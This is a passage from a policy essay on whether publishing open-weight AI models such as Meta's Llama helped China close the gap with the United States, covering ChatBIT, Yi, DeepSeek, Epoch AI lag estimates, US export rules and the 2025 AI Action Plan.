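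The point about startups and universities is easier to support. In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles identified more than 250 publications that used open models in ways that required access to the weights. Showing that the United States benefited more than other countries is harder. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), the software site GitHub counted nearly 150,000 open generative-AI projects in 2024, about twice as many as the year before, with a surge of contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America. An American firm's weights can speed up innovation both in the United States and abroad, so they increase the US lead only if Americans benefit more.

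In an interview with Bloomberg that same week, Zuckerberg called it unrealistic for the United States ever to be years ahead of China, but said that a lead of a few months can "compound" into a clear advantage. In the transcript published in ChainCatcher's *Zuckerberg's In-Depth Interview* (2024), he rejects a lead of five to ten years as a goal and suggests six to eight months instead.

This was a fair guess, since Epoch AI later estimated the average Chinese lag at seven months. But it does not help the case for publishing, because a single release near the frontier could remove a larger share of a small lead. And if a small lead compounds because the leader's better models speed up its research, publishing those models gives rivals some of the same speedup. Zuckerberg could reply that the lead compounds through computing power, talent and customers, which downloading a model does not transfer.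 His argument would then depend on those advantages and hardly at all on the claim about theft.

The essay also argued more generally that if everyone has models of a similar generation, governments and companies with more computing power can keep less well-equipped bad actors in check. This might work against a criminal gang, but China has far more computing power than a gang does. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, objected that the most authoritarian states would probably use Llama to hold on to power. Miotti objected that equal access does not mean equal strength, because defenders have to succeed every time while attackers need to succeed only once.

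None of this shows how far behind the frontier Llama was. If Llama 3.1 was a month or two behind the best closed models, its release could have erased most of a seven-month US lead, but if it was a year behind, the release might not have reduced that lead at all.

### A finished model to adapt

A release like Llama's gives foreign developers, among other things, a model they can fine-tune for their own purposes. Soon after the first LLaMA appeared, developers in China trained it further on Chinese text and published the result as Chinese-LLaMA-Alpaca, which Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* cites in its account of this period.

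The best-known case is ChatBIT, a military chatbot that six Chinese researchers described in a paper in June 2024. Two of their three institutions belong to the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's main research body. The researchers fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama model to gather and process intelligence and answer military questions. They hoped to use it later for strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions.

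It is not entirely clear which Llama model they used. Pomfret and Pang name Llama 2 but give its release date as February 2023, when the first LLaMA came out. The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* calls the model "Llama-13B". Either way, the base model was small and between 11 and 16 months old when the paper appeared.

There is little evidence that ChatBIT worked well. The researchers reported that it outperformed some models that were about 90% as capable as GPT-4, but did not explain how they measured this or say whether anyone had put the system into service. Their military data consisted of 100,000 dialogue records, which Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president of AI research at Meta, called "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models. Her comparison is slightly unfair, since fine-tuning needs far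 less data than training from scratch, but Meta's critics had no better evidence that the chatbot worked well.

By then, the army's researchers could also have used a Chinese model. In test results that the Chinese startup 01.AI published in March 2024, the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 scored between 28% and 35% on a set of Chinese exam questions, where guessing would give about 25%. Qwen-Chat, a model of almost the same size from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored about 70%, and its weights were also free to download. Fine-tuning on Chinese text would have improved the Llama model, but Qwen-Chat would have been a much better starting point.

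ChatBIT is therefore weak evidence about the gap at the frontier, but it does show that a licence cannot control who uses a published model. Meta told Reuters that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised, but it had almost no way to enforce that restriction. A commentary from RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, makes the same point about Llama 3. Pomfret and Pang also found a paper in which two researchers at the state aircraft maker AVIC described using Llama 2 to train strategies for jamming in airborne electronic warfare, and another about using Llama to help police process data. People who object to any Chinese military use of American technology have a legitimate complaint, whether or not such use affects the US lead.

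### A design to copy

A developer can also copy a model's architecture, the arrangement of layers and calculations that its weights fit into, and train new weights. 01.AI, founded by the computer scientist Kai-Fu Lee, did this with Llama's architecture for its Yi models in late 2023. One newsletter called Yi a "Llama lookalike".

01.AI's own paper, *Yi* (2024), confirms that the company based its code on LLaMA's, with some changes. For example, 01.AI's smaller models use a memory-saving method that Meta had used only in the largest Llama 2. 01.AI trained Yi from scratch on 3.1 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, without using Meta's weights. The company credited its results mainly to careful data selection, and it wrote and checked fewer than 10,000 fine-tuning examples by hand.

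| Test | Yi 34B | Llama 2 70B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General exam questions (MMLU) | 76.3 | 69.7 | 69.1 | 83.0 |
| Chinese exam questions (C-Eval) | 81.4 | 50.1 | 52.5 | 69.9 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 67.2 | 56.8 | 57.1 | 92.0 |
| Writing code (HumanEval) | 23.2 | 31.7 | 48.1 | 67.0 |

These figures are 01.AI's own. Yi beat a Llama model twice its size on everything in the table except code, and it beat GPT-4 on Chinese exams. But 01.AI still saw "a huge gap" between GPT-4 and open models in reasoning, code and mathematics. Copying Llama's design helped the company pass Llama, but it did not bring Yi level with GPT-4, the best closed model, which had been out since March 2023.

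Meta had itself taken the design's main features from earlier models. Touvron and colleagues credited one to GPT-3, another to Google's PaLM and a third to GPT-Neo, an earlier open model. A Chinese team could have assembled the same features from published papers, but Meta's design spared it from working out which ones worked well together and gave it a format that other people's software already supported. This probably saved a new company some months and an experienced one less time, but nobody has measured it.

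DeepSeek's first general language model, released in November 2023 with up to 67 billion parameters, had a similar history. DeepSeek largely followed LLaMA's design, trained the model from scratch on two trillion tokens, and reported that it beat Llama 2 70B, especially in code, mathematics and reasoning. Within six months the company had switched to its own design. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, explained why in a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. The interviewer remarked that most Chinese companies copied Llama's architecture. Liang thought this reasonable for a company that wanted to release a product quickly, but he estimated that Llama's structure was two generations behind the international frontier in training efficiency and running costs.

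DeepSeek's replacement for Llama's architecture, introduced in its V2 model in May 2024, cut the memory needed for one part of the calculation to between 5% and 13% of what the usual method takes. The company could sell V2's output for about a seventh of the price of Llama 3 70B's. Developers trying to reach the frontier with limited chips now had reason to move away from Llama's architecture.

An architecture can spread without weights, since a paper or a few pages of code is enough to describe it. If Meta had published only its paper and code in February 2023, 01.AI and DeepSeek could still have done almost everything described here.

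### A teacher and a recipe

Llama 3.1 was large enough to produce useful training material for other models. Meta changed its licence to allow this, and Zuckerberg told Bloomberg that the model would be a "teacher" that many organisations could use to create their own. Meta had already used the 405-billion-parameter model to improve the smaller ones. It had also used Llama 2 to judge the quality of web pages, then trained a faster program on those judgements to help choose the text for Llama 3.

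A developer that runs the teacher model on its own machines is safe from account closures and can see the probability the model gives to every possible next word, not only the chosen one. But a Chinese developer that wanted the best teacher in 2024 would have turned to GPT-4o or Claude, regardless of their terms of service. There is no well-documented case from this period of a leading Chinese model that depended on Llama's outputs.

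The technical report may have been more useful to an experienced developer than the weights. It explains how Meta removed duplicate and low-quality pages and gives the final mix of training text: about half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% languages other than English. It also describes how Meta trained many small models to predict the best size for a large one. From these experiments, Meta estimated that the best model for its budget would have 402 billion parameters and be trained on 16.55 trillion tokens, very close to what it then built. The report also covers the layout of a network of 24,000 chips, the division of the model among them, and the breakdowns, including 148 interruptions from faulty chips.

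Meta kept Llama 3.1's training data secret. The model was less open in this respect than the first LLaMA, for which Meta had listed every data source and its share of the total. Zuckerberg said only that the company had used public Facebook and Instagram posts and licensed material.

The recipe also suited a company with plenty of chips. Meta chose a simple design over one that needed less computing power because the simple design was more stable to train, and it attributed most of the model's improvement to better data and larger scale. A Chinese developer without access to 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, the number Meta used, could learn from the chapters on data but could not carry out the rest of the recipe.

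By 2024 Meta was also using methods published abroad. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* cites a DeepSeek paper as a precedent for how Meta found web pages about code and mathematics. This was openness in Bostrom's sense, the publication of methods, and Americans benefited from it too.

### How far open models trailed closed ones

In November 2024 Epoch AI published an estimate of how far Llama and other open models were behind the frontier. Open models took 5 to 22 months to match a score first reached by a closed model, depending on the benchmark. Epoch also found that the largest open models were about 15 months behind in the amount of computing used to train them. In an interview with TIME, lead researcher Ben Cottier put the overall lag at about one year. Llama 3.1 405B had taken about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4.

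Open models were also slow to catch up on other tests. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that Llama 3.1 405B took more than a year to reach GPT-4's level on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code. By then, Anthropic's newer models were well ahead. On *clembench-2024* (2024), which tests models through conversational games, the best open model trailed the best closed one by 55 points in June 2023, 41 in November and 25 in May 2024. Llama 3 70B was responsible for the last reduction, partly because it was much better at following the games' formatting rules.

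The estimate of a one-year lag has some weaknesses. Its range of 5 to 22 months is wide, and the lag depends on which tasks matter. Epoch AI later used its Capabilities Index and found an average lag of only three months. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) repeats that figure for comparison with 2026. The average covers the start of 2023 to October 2025, so it includes most of a year in which open models were closer to the frontier. The index method may also count near-ties as catching up, as Epoch AI's 2026 calculation does.

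Public benchmarks may also overstate the performance of open models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis from 2026, found them 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. That result is from a later period, but developers could also train for public tests in 2024. A lag of about a year is therefore a reasonable estimate for mid-2024, though it could be several months too long.

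The study compared open models with closed ones regardless of origin, and did not measure the gap between the United States and China. But because Meta had published the best-known open models of the time, the study gives a fair idea of how far behind the frontier a Chinese developer relying on American weights would have been.

### Whether Llama narrowed the gap

The dates suggest that Llama contributed little to China's progress at the frontier. A Chinese model passed GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index in May 2024, two months before Meta released Llama 3.1 405B. The release therefore did not help China's leading developers reach the GPT-4 level, because they already had a comparable model. The two dates come from different Epoch AI studies, and their order could change under a single method, but even then Llama is unlikely to have come early enough to save those developers much time.

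American weights had a clearer advantage in 2023. Llama 2 70B was available about four months before Yi and DeepSeek's first model, so a Chinese company that wanted a decent English-language model that summer could download one instead of waiting. The research firm SemiAnalysis calls Llama 2 the first open model to come near the frontier. Still, the benefit was modest. By 01.AI's figures, Llama 2 70B matched GPT-3.5 on general exam questions but was well behind it at writing code, and well behind GPT-4 on every test.

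The overall trend is also evidence against the idea that Llama was closing the gap. The longest Chinese lag that Epoch AI has recorded was the fourteen months to May 2024, and Llama 2 was free to download for most of that time. China might have been even further behind without it, and the benefits of Llama's design and software may have taken a while to appear in Chinese models. But if American weights were reducing the American lead, the effect should have been easiest to see in this period, because Chinese developers had few good open models of their own.

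The best argument on the other side is about computing power. According to ChinaTalk, DeepSeek's parent company had acquired 10,000 A100 chips. At the speed Meta reported for its A100s in 2023, those chips could have trained the first LLaMA in a little over four days, so its weights saved the company almost no computing. Training Llama 3.1 405B would have taken all 10,000 chips nearly ten months. A company with only those chips could not easily have made Meta's largest model by the same method.

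It is unclear how many developers were in that position. One analyst guessed that DeepSeek had more than 50,000 newer Nvidia chips by late 2024. If they were all as fast as Meta's H100s, DeepSeek could have done the same training in about three weeks. DeepSeek was also looking for methods that needed less computing power, because Liang believed that China needed up to four times as much as the best foreign developers to get the same result. He attributed half of this handicap to model design and training and half to inefficient use of data. Meta's weights did not reduce that handicap for the next model DeepSeek trained. When the interviewer asked about raising funds, Liang said that the problem had never been money but the ban on shipments of advanced chips.

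## DeepSeek and Washington's encouragement of open weights, 2025

A week after Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, the US Commerce Department recommended that the government leave open-weight models unrestricted. The objection to such models had been that American releases would help China. Then the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, which was good enough that American officials also had to consider what would happen if the rest of the world built on Chinese models. A year after the recommendation, a new administration went further and encouraged American firms to release open-weight models.

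### Watching instead of restricting

In an executive order of October 2023, President Biden had asked for advice on open weights. NTIA (2024) advised the government to monitor open models for risks but not to restrict the weights of systems then available. The report's chapter *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* compares this approach with restricting weights and with simply accepting or promoting openness.

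The agency's main difficulty was a lack of evidence. It wanted to know the marginal risk of open weights, meaning the risk they add beyond that of closed models and other existing tools. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes officials as writing that "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult", even with perfect predictions of model performance. They also admitted they could offer little insight into future open models.

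Since nobody can recall published weights, monitoring helps prevent harm only if the warning comes before the release. NTIA expected to get that warning from closed models, because their abilities were good indicators of what open models would later do. It therefore wanted audits of certain closed models, especially those more capable than the best open ones. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that open models lagged closed ones by about a year, so officials who found a dangerous ability in a closed model would have had about that long to act. They would have only a month if an American firm published a model one month behind the frontier. If the open model came from China, they could use the time to prepare defences but could not stop the release.

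The report had no legal force. In *The White House's Plan for Open Models*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, AI researcher Nathan Lambert describes it as favourable to open models but limited in its power to set an agenda. Still, the Commerce Department relied on the report six months later when it wrote a binding regulation.

### A control tied to the best open model

On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI diffusion rule. The rule covered exports of advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced closed models. It would have been the first American export control on model weights, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*.

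Leading American firms wanted to keep copies of their closed models' weights in foreign data centres to serve customers there. None was offering to sell the weights to China, but BIS worried about theft. Its rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), notes that thieves who copy a model's weights can send them anywhere instantly. BIS also hoped that a slower spread would give people time to understand the risks of each generation of models and develop safeguards before the weights reached the whole world. This resembles the argument for spending a lead, except that it delays the spread of finished models and does not require anyone to slow development.

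Publishing the weights eliminates that delay, yet BIS exempted published models. American export rules generally do not cover published software and technology, and BIS also cited the NTIA report. The White House fact sheet *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), issued the same day, said the rule would not "in any way inhibit" the publication of weights.

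The exemption affected closed models too. The control worked like this:

1. BIS used the amount of computing in a model's training as a proxy for its ability, as Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) explains.
2. A closed model came under control if its training took at least 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning.
3. A published model was exempt, however large it was.
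4. A closed model was also exempt, even above 10^26 operations, if it was less powerful than the most advanced open-weight model, according to BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025). Here too, the measure of power was training operations.

The effective threshold was therefore the larger of 10^26 operations and the number used to train the most heavily trained open model. Llama 3.1 405B had taken 3.8 × 10^25 operations, so in January 2025 the threshold was 10^26. If Meta had then published a model that took 3 × 10^26, the threshold would have risen to that number, and another American firm could have exported a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations without a licence under this rule. National Law Review's *The Parting Blow* (2025) describes the scale as floating upwards with published models. Only a new record above 10^26 would have loosened the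 control, but a Chinese release could have done so as well, because the test applied regardless of the publisher's nationality.

Closed models built from published ones were exempt too, up to a limit on the extra training that lawyers summarised differently. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) puts the limit at 10^25 operations or 10% of the training, whichever is higher, while National Law Review puts it at 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the operations used to train the most advanced open model.

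There was a sensible reason for the floating threshold. If anyone can download a better model, requiring a licence to export a worse one burdens the exporter without denying a rival anything. But the threshold also let one firm's release change the legal controls on other firms' models. A spoiler could have reduced the national lead and also removed a control on its competitors' weights.

The same rule left people free to use closed models through apps and programming interfaces, so it did little to limit distillation. In its more ambitious provisions on chips, the government tried to set a lag directly. BIS set quotas for approved data-centre operators in countries outside a group of close allies. According to Gibson Dunn, BIS explained that these quotas would allow clusters about 12 months, or one generation, behind those needed for the most advanced models.

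The control on weights never had any practical effect. BIS believed that no existing model met the control's conditions, though it expected some to do so soon. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. According to Steptoe, the administration objected that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations. Neither objection concerned open weights, which the rule did not restrict.

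### What V3 and R1 changed

DeepSeek published V3, a general-purpose model, on 26 December 2024, and R1, a reasoning model built on it, on 20 January 2025. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, which makes it much cheaper to train and run than its size suggests. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to sell in China under earlier export controls. The company put the cost of the final training run at $5.6 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. That figure excludes salaries, earlier experiments and failed attempts, so it cannot be compared with estimates of what an American firm spends developing a model.

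DeepSeek compared both models with OpenAI's:

| Test (scores in %) | V3 | GPT-4o | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General exam questions (MMLU) | 88.5 | 87.2 | 90.8 | 91.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 59.1 | 49.9 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 39.2 | 9.3 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| Fixing real software faults (SWE-bench Verified) | 42.0 | 38.8 | 49.2 | 48.9 |

V3 beat GPT-4o on all four tests, though Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet still beat V3 on science and software. R1 was about level with o1, the best reasoning model OpenAI then sold, which it had previewed in September 2024 and released in full in December. Measured from that preview, China's best reasoning model was roughly four months behind the first American one. But OpenAI had already announced a better model, o3, which was not yet on sale and had scored nearly 97% on the same mathematics competition.

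DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which allows nearly any use, including training other models on R1's outputs. It kept its training data private but published an account of its main method, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and training rewards the attempts that succeed. OpenAI had invented this kind of model with o1, but it had released little about how it trained o1 and hid the model's full reasoning from users. R1's users could read all of its reasoning. American developers could therefore learn how to build such a model from a Chinese release.

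DeepSeek also built on an American company's open weights. Alongside R1, it published six smaller models, two based on Meta's Llama and four on Alibaba's Qwen. It made them by fine-tuning the existing models on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked solutions to problems. The 70-billion-parameter Llama version scored 70.0% on the mathematics competition, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen version scored 72.6%. Both beat OpenAI's o1-mini, which scored 63.6%. The American company Perplexity soon retrained R1 itself to answer questions that the Chinese government censors, and published the result.

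These models are the clearest case so far of a leading Chinese developer using Meta's weights, but they are weak evidence that the weights helped China catch up. DeepSeek had already built R1 without Llama. The smaller models spread an ability that DeepSeek already had, and a Chinese model less than half the size of the Llama model worked slightly better as a base. Closed American models may have contributed more. OpenAI said that month that it had seen evidence of its models being distilled by DeepSeek.

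One of DeepSeek's experiments shows how much a strong open model could help a rival. Qwen's 32-billion-parameter model scored 47.0% on the mathematics competition when DeepSeek applied R1's training method to it directly, and 72.6% when it learned from R1's solutions instead. A developer with access to a stronger "teacher" model can therefore skip much of the work, at least for a small model. DeepSeek added that surpassing the teacher might still require stronger base models and more training. An American release could give Chinese developers a similar shortcut, but only if it were better than the teacher models they already had.

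DeepSeek's efficiency would also have caused trouble for the diffusion rule. By the usual rule of thumb, training V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of Llama 3.1 405B's total, yet V3 scored higher on most of DeepSeek's tests. A ranking by training computation would have put Llama far ahead. If a small open model had matched a closed one above the threshold, BIS would have gone on controlling something that people could already get. If a firm had published a huge but mediocre model, BIS would have stopped controlling better closed models that had needed less computation. The second case was plausible, since Meta's Llama 4, released in April 2025, underperformed expectations, according to *Beyond the Binary*.

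Investors reacted to R1 before most officials did. On 27 January 2025, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, partly because people doubted that AI would need as many chips as they had thought. *Model Panic*, from the American free-market think tank R Street, calls the release "a strategic shock". Once R1 was free to download, an American firm could publish any model up to R1's level without giving Chinese developers a better one than they already had. A ban on such releases would no longer have kept that level of ability from anyone.

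R1 also became popular abroad. Stanford HAI says V3 and R1 appealed to users because they were free to use and adapt, fairly cheap to run, and good enough for many tasks, even where other models performed better. If many companies and governments chose models on that basis, the United States could continue to have the most capable models and still lose users to China.

### What the Action Plan asked for

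The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, included a section headed "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI". Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) called the section unexpected because some members of the administration worried that China was benefiting from knowledge the United States shared.

The section on open models, as archived in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), gives three practical reasons for supporting them, none of which depends on competition with China. Startups can use open models without depending on a closed provider. Businesses and governments can use them with sensitive data that they cannot send to an outside company. Academics often need a model's weights, and sometimes its training data, to do rigorous experiments.

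The administration also wanted the United States to have "leading open models founded on American values". It argued that open models had "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in some areas of business and in academic research. Elsewhere in the plan, it told CAISI to check Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points, so part of the worry concerned what foreign users would learn from a Chinese model. The administration did not claim that open weights would make American models better than Chinese ones.

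It then recommended five actions:

- **A better market for computing power.** Startups and academics who want many chips often have to sign long contracts with the largest cloud companies. The administration proposed spot markets, where customers buy computing for immediate use, and forward markets, where they agree a price now for computing later. These would make chips easier to hire but would not subsidise them.
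- **Access to private resources.** The government would work with technology companies to give researchers more computing, models, data and software through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a pilot programme led by the National Science Foundation.
- **A permanent NAIRR.** The government would build the staff and systems to run the programme for the long term and connect more researchers to it.
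- **A research strategy.** The White House science office would lead a new national plan for federal spending on AI research.
- **Wider use.** NTIA, which a year earlier had advised watching open models, would bring people together to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt them.

Only the last of these mentions open models, and it promotes using them rather than building them. It does not specify American models, so a business could follow it by adopting Qwen. The other four would help startups with closed models about as much as those with open ones. None of the five pays anyone to build a frontier open model or sets a target for how good American open models should be.

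The administration also left the decision "whether and how to release" a model to its developer, which protects firms that want to keep their weights private as much as those that want to publish. The federal government thus declined to act as the common institution that firms could defer to. It encouraged firms that wanted to publish near the frontier but did not help those that wanted their competitors to hold back.

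### Open weights beside chip controls

The administration promised in the same plan to deny foreign adversaries access to advanced computing. It proposed to explore location checks on chips, watch for smuggling in more countries, control more of the parts used in chip-making machines, and press allies to adopt American controls, using tariffs if necessary. It also wanted to export complete packages of American chips, models and software to any country willing to join an American alliance, while preventing adversaries from "free-riding on our innovation and investment".

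This appears to contradict the support for open weights. Anyone who downloads a model is free-riding on its developer's investment, and an adversary can do so as easily as an ally. Open-weight models are the only part of the proposed export package that the United States cannot sell to allies while withholding it from adversaries.

But the plan's open-weight section and its chip controls were largely compatible in the summer of 2025. A downloaded model does not include the chips that China needs to train more models or run many copies. Downloading it also saves Chinese firms hardly any computing if it is no better than the models they have already published, and by that summer they had strong open models of their own.

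They conflict if the published model is well ahead of China's best. Chinese firms could then use it instead of spending months of scarce computing power on training an equivalent, and use their chips to run it or to work on their next project. The plan is ambiguous on this point, because "leading open models" can mean the best of the open models or open models that compete with the best closed ones. The first meaning would only require an American firm to do better than DeepSeek and Alibaba, while the second would require it to publish a model at the frontier.

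Encouraging open weights is also in tension with the plan's account of American leadership. In its section on national security testing, the administration wrote that the risks in American frontier models were probably a preview of what adversaries would soon have. NTIA had used the same reasoning about closed and open models a year earlier. The preview is useful only while foreign models lag behind American ones, and publishing a frontier model's weights would shorten that lag to the time it takes to download them.

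The administration weakened the chip controls more by allowing chip sales than by encouraging open weights. It blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 but agreed in July to let them resume, and in December Trump announced that he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200. The H20 is poor at training models compared with Nvidia's best chips but good at running finished ones. Chips like that make a downloaded model more useful, so open weights and looser chip controls together can help a rival more than either would alone.

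### Money and machines by the end of 2025

Federal money followed within weeks, though it was a small amount by the industry's standards. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation and Nvidia announced $152 million over five years for a project to build open models for scientific research, led by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle. The foundation would provide $75 million and Nvidia $77 million. Unlike Meta or DeepSeek, Ai2 publishes its training data and code along with its weights. The foundation also invited proposals for a centre to run the NAIRR permanently.

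The grant comes to about $30 million a year. If Ai2 spent all of it on chip time at the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed, it could buy about 15 million chip-hours, enough for five training runs like V3's or about half of one like Llama 3.1 405B's. The money also has to cover staff, experiments and equipment. It could support good research models like Ai2's Olmo 3, released in November 2025 with up to 32 billion parameters, but it could not pay for a competitor to the leading closed models.

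Nvidia had a commercial reason to contribute. It sells chips to people who run open models as well as to the firms that make closed ones, and a supply of free models gives more customers a reason to buy hardware. Nvidia's interest in open weights, like Meta's, does not depend on whether they help or hurt the US lead.

Lambert, who worked at Ai2, thought the United States needed a much larger effort. In August 2025 he launched the ATOM Project (American Truly Open Models), a public campaign for American labs that would build leading open models with 10,000 or more advanced chips. He argued that Chinese developers, especially Alibaba and DeepSeek, had overtaken Americans in open models, and that researchers and startups building on the Chinese models would gradually move the centre of AI research towards China. In the same week, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models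 since 2019.

At $2 per chip-hour, running 10,000 chips all year would cost about $175 million, nearly six times the annual value of the Ai2 grant. That many H100s could repeat the training of Llama 3.1 405B in about four months. A cluster of this size would have been enough to challenge the best Chinese open models of 2025, but American companies were already training closed models on much larger clusters. Even if the campaign had got the open models it wanted, they could therefore still have trailed the frontier.

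By the end of the year, American policy had not reversed the trend that worried Lambert. Stanford HAI judged that Chinese open models appeared to be pulling ahead of American ones in adoption. It based this on downloads and the number of models built from existing ones, but cautioned that both are imperfect indicators because no central source records who runs a model on their own machines. Five months was also too short for the plan's slower measures to have much effect.

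### The world's supplier or months ahead

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with a quotation from Trump about securing "global technological dominance". Dominance could mean that most of the world uses American technology, or that American technology is more advanced than anyone else's. People who call for American leadership in AI often want both, but a country can have one without the other.

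One kind of lead is being the world's default supplier, which depends on how many people, companies and governments build on a country's chips and models. The Biden administration was referring to this in January 2025 when it wrote that the world's AI should run "on American rails", as was the Trump administration when it wrote that open models could become global standards. Another kind is being months ahead, which depends on how the best American model compares with a rival's. Developers could use those months to work on safety. At the end of 2025, the United States was still months ahead, but China was gaining as a supplier of open models.

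Supporters of open weights mostly base their case on supply. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* argues that a closed provider will build only a limited number of products around its model, while anyone can adapt an open model to a particular task, so more people find AI useful. In *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, Daniels and Dohmen (2026) treat open models as a way for the United States and China to gain influence, and recommend more American support for them, recalibrated export controls, and incentives for firms to use permissive licences.

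An open-weight model gives its maker less influence than a paid product does, though. The maker earns nothing directly from a download and cannot cut anyone off, and people can run an American model on Chinese chips. The benefits come more gradually, as engineers get used to the model's tools, researchers publish improvements that its maker can adopt, and the values built into it reach more users. These benefits are real, but someone who wants the United States to control the world's AI supply would get more from selling chips or access to closed models, both of which can be sold without giving rivals the weights.

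How much an American open-weight release shortens the US lead, measured in months, depends on how good the released model is. Suppose the best Chinese model has open weights and is seven months behind the American frontier, and Chinese developers can use an American release immediately.

| What American firms publish | Best open model in the world | China's lag just after release |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Chinese | 7 months |
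| A model 9 months behind the frontier | Chinese | 7 months |
| A model 6 months behind | American | 6 months |
| A model 1 month behind | American | 1 month |

Releasing the model six months behind makes the United States the supplier of the world's best open model and shortens its lead by one month. Releasing the model one month behind may attract more users, but it shortens the lead by another five months. If most users want something free, cheap to run and good enough, as Stanford HAI found with DeepSeek's models, giving up those five months adds relatively little influence. A government that wanted both kinds of leadership would therefore prefer American open models to stay slightly better than China's and well short of the frontier.

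That margin would be hard to maintain. Chinese firms could study or build on the American model and publish a better one, and an American firm would then have to release a model closer to the frontier to regain first place among open models. The US lead would shrink with each round if these releases advanced Chinese research, and recover between rounds if they did not. In 2025, no American agency was responsible for setting the margin. Each firm could decide how close to the frontier to publish, and a firm that wanted the most users had a reason to publish the best model it could afford to give away.

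## What American firms opened and kept closed, mid-2025 to late 2026

Meta took three different approaches to releasing its models within eighteen months. It published the weights of its newest models in April 2025, kept the next generation closed a year later, and in October 2026 published a strong model just after launching a better one that it kept closed. OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and others also released open weights in this period, but none of these firms reached the frontier by releasing open weights.

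### Meta closes its models

Meta released two Llama 4 models in April 2025, Maverick with 400 billion parameters and Scout with 109 billion. Both use only 17 billion parameters for each token. Maverick initially ranked second on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models, but Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation. The downloadable version ranked far lower. Critics also accused Meta of training the models on test questions, which the company denied. A year later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described the Llama 4 family as having fallen significantly behind its rivals.

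At the end of July 2025, a week after the Trump administration encouraged firms to publish open weights, Zuckerberg warned that Meta might publish less. He wrote that superintelligence, AI that surpasses people at everything, would bring new safety concerns, and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", according to Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*. He had already said on a podcast in 2024 that a large enough change in AI's abilities could make publishing unsafe.

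Meta's next major model, Muse Spark, was closed. A team led by Alexandr Wang, who joined Meta in 2025 as part of a $15 billion deal with his data company Scale AI, built it in nine months. Meta launched it inside its own assistant on 8 April 2026 without releasing the weights, which Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called a pivot from the company's open-source strategy.

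Wang still wanted to keep some models open. According to Axios, he saw OpenAI and Anthropic as increasingly focused on governments and businesses, while Meta served consumers and could give developers an open American model. But he indicated that some of the largest models would stay proprietary. Meta also wanted to withhold some components from any open version and ensure that these versions added no new level of safety risk. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg promised on launch day that the Muse family would include new open models.

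Muse Spark was some way short of the frontier. A Meta executive said that it did not set a new state of the art, and the company conceded a gap in coding, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026). Meta gave more detail three weeks after the launch in its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026):

| Test | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
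|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research tasks (AIRS-Bench) | 64.8 | 74.3 | 74.1 | 78.5 |
| Machine-learning competitions (MLE-bench) | 15.8 | 18.6 | 52.0 | 40.7 |
| Hacking challenges (CyBench) | 65.4 | none given | 93.0 | none given |
| Laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 87.3 | 77.5 | none given | 89.9 |

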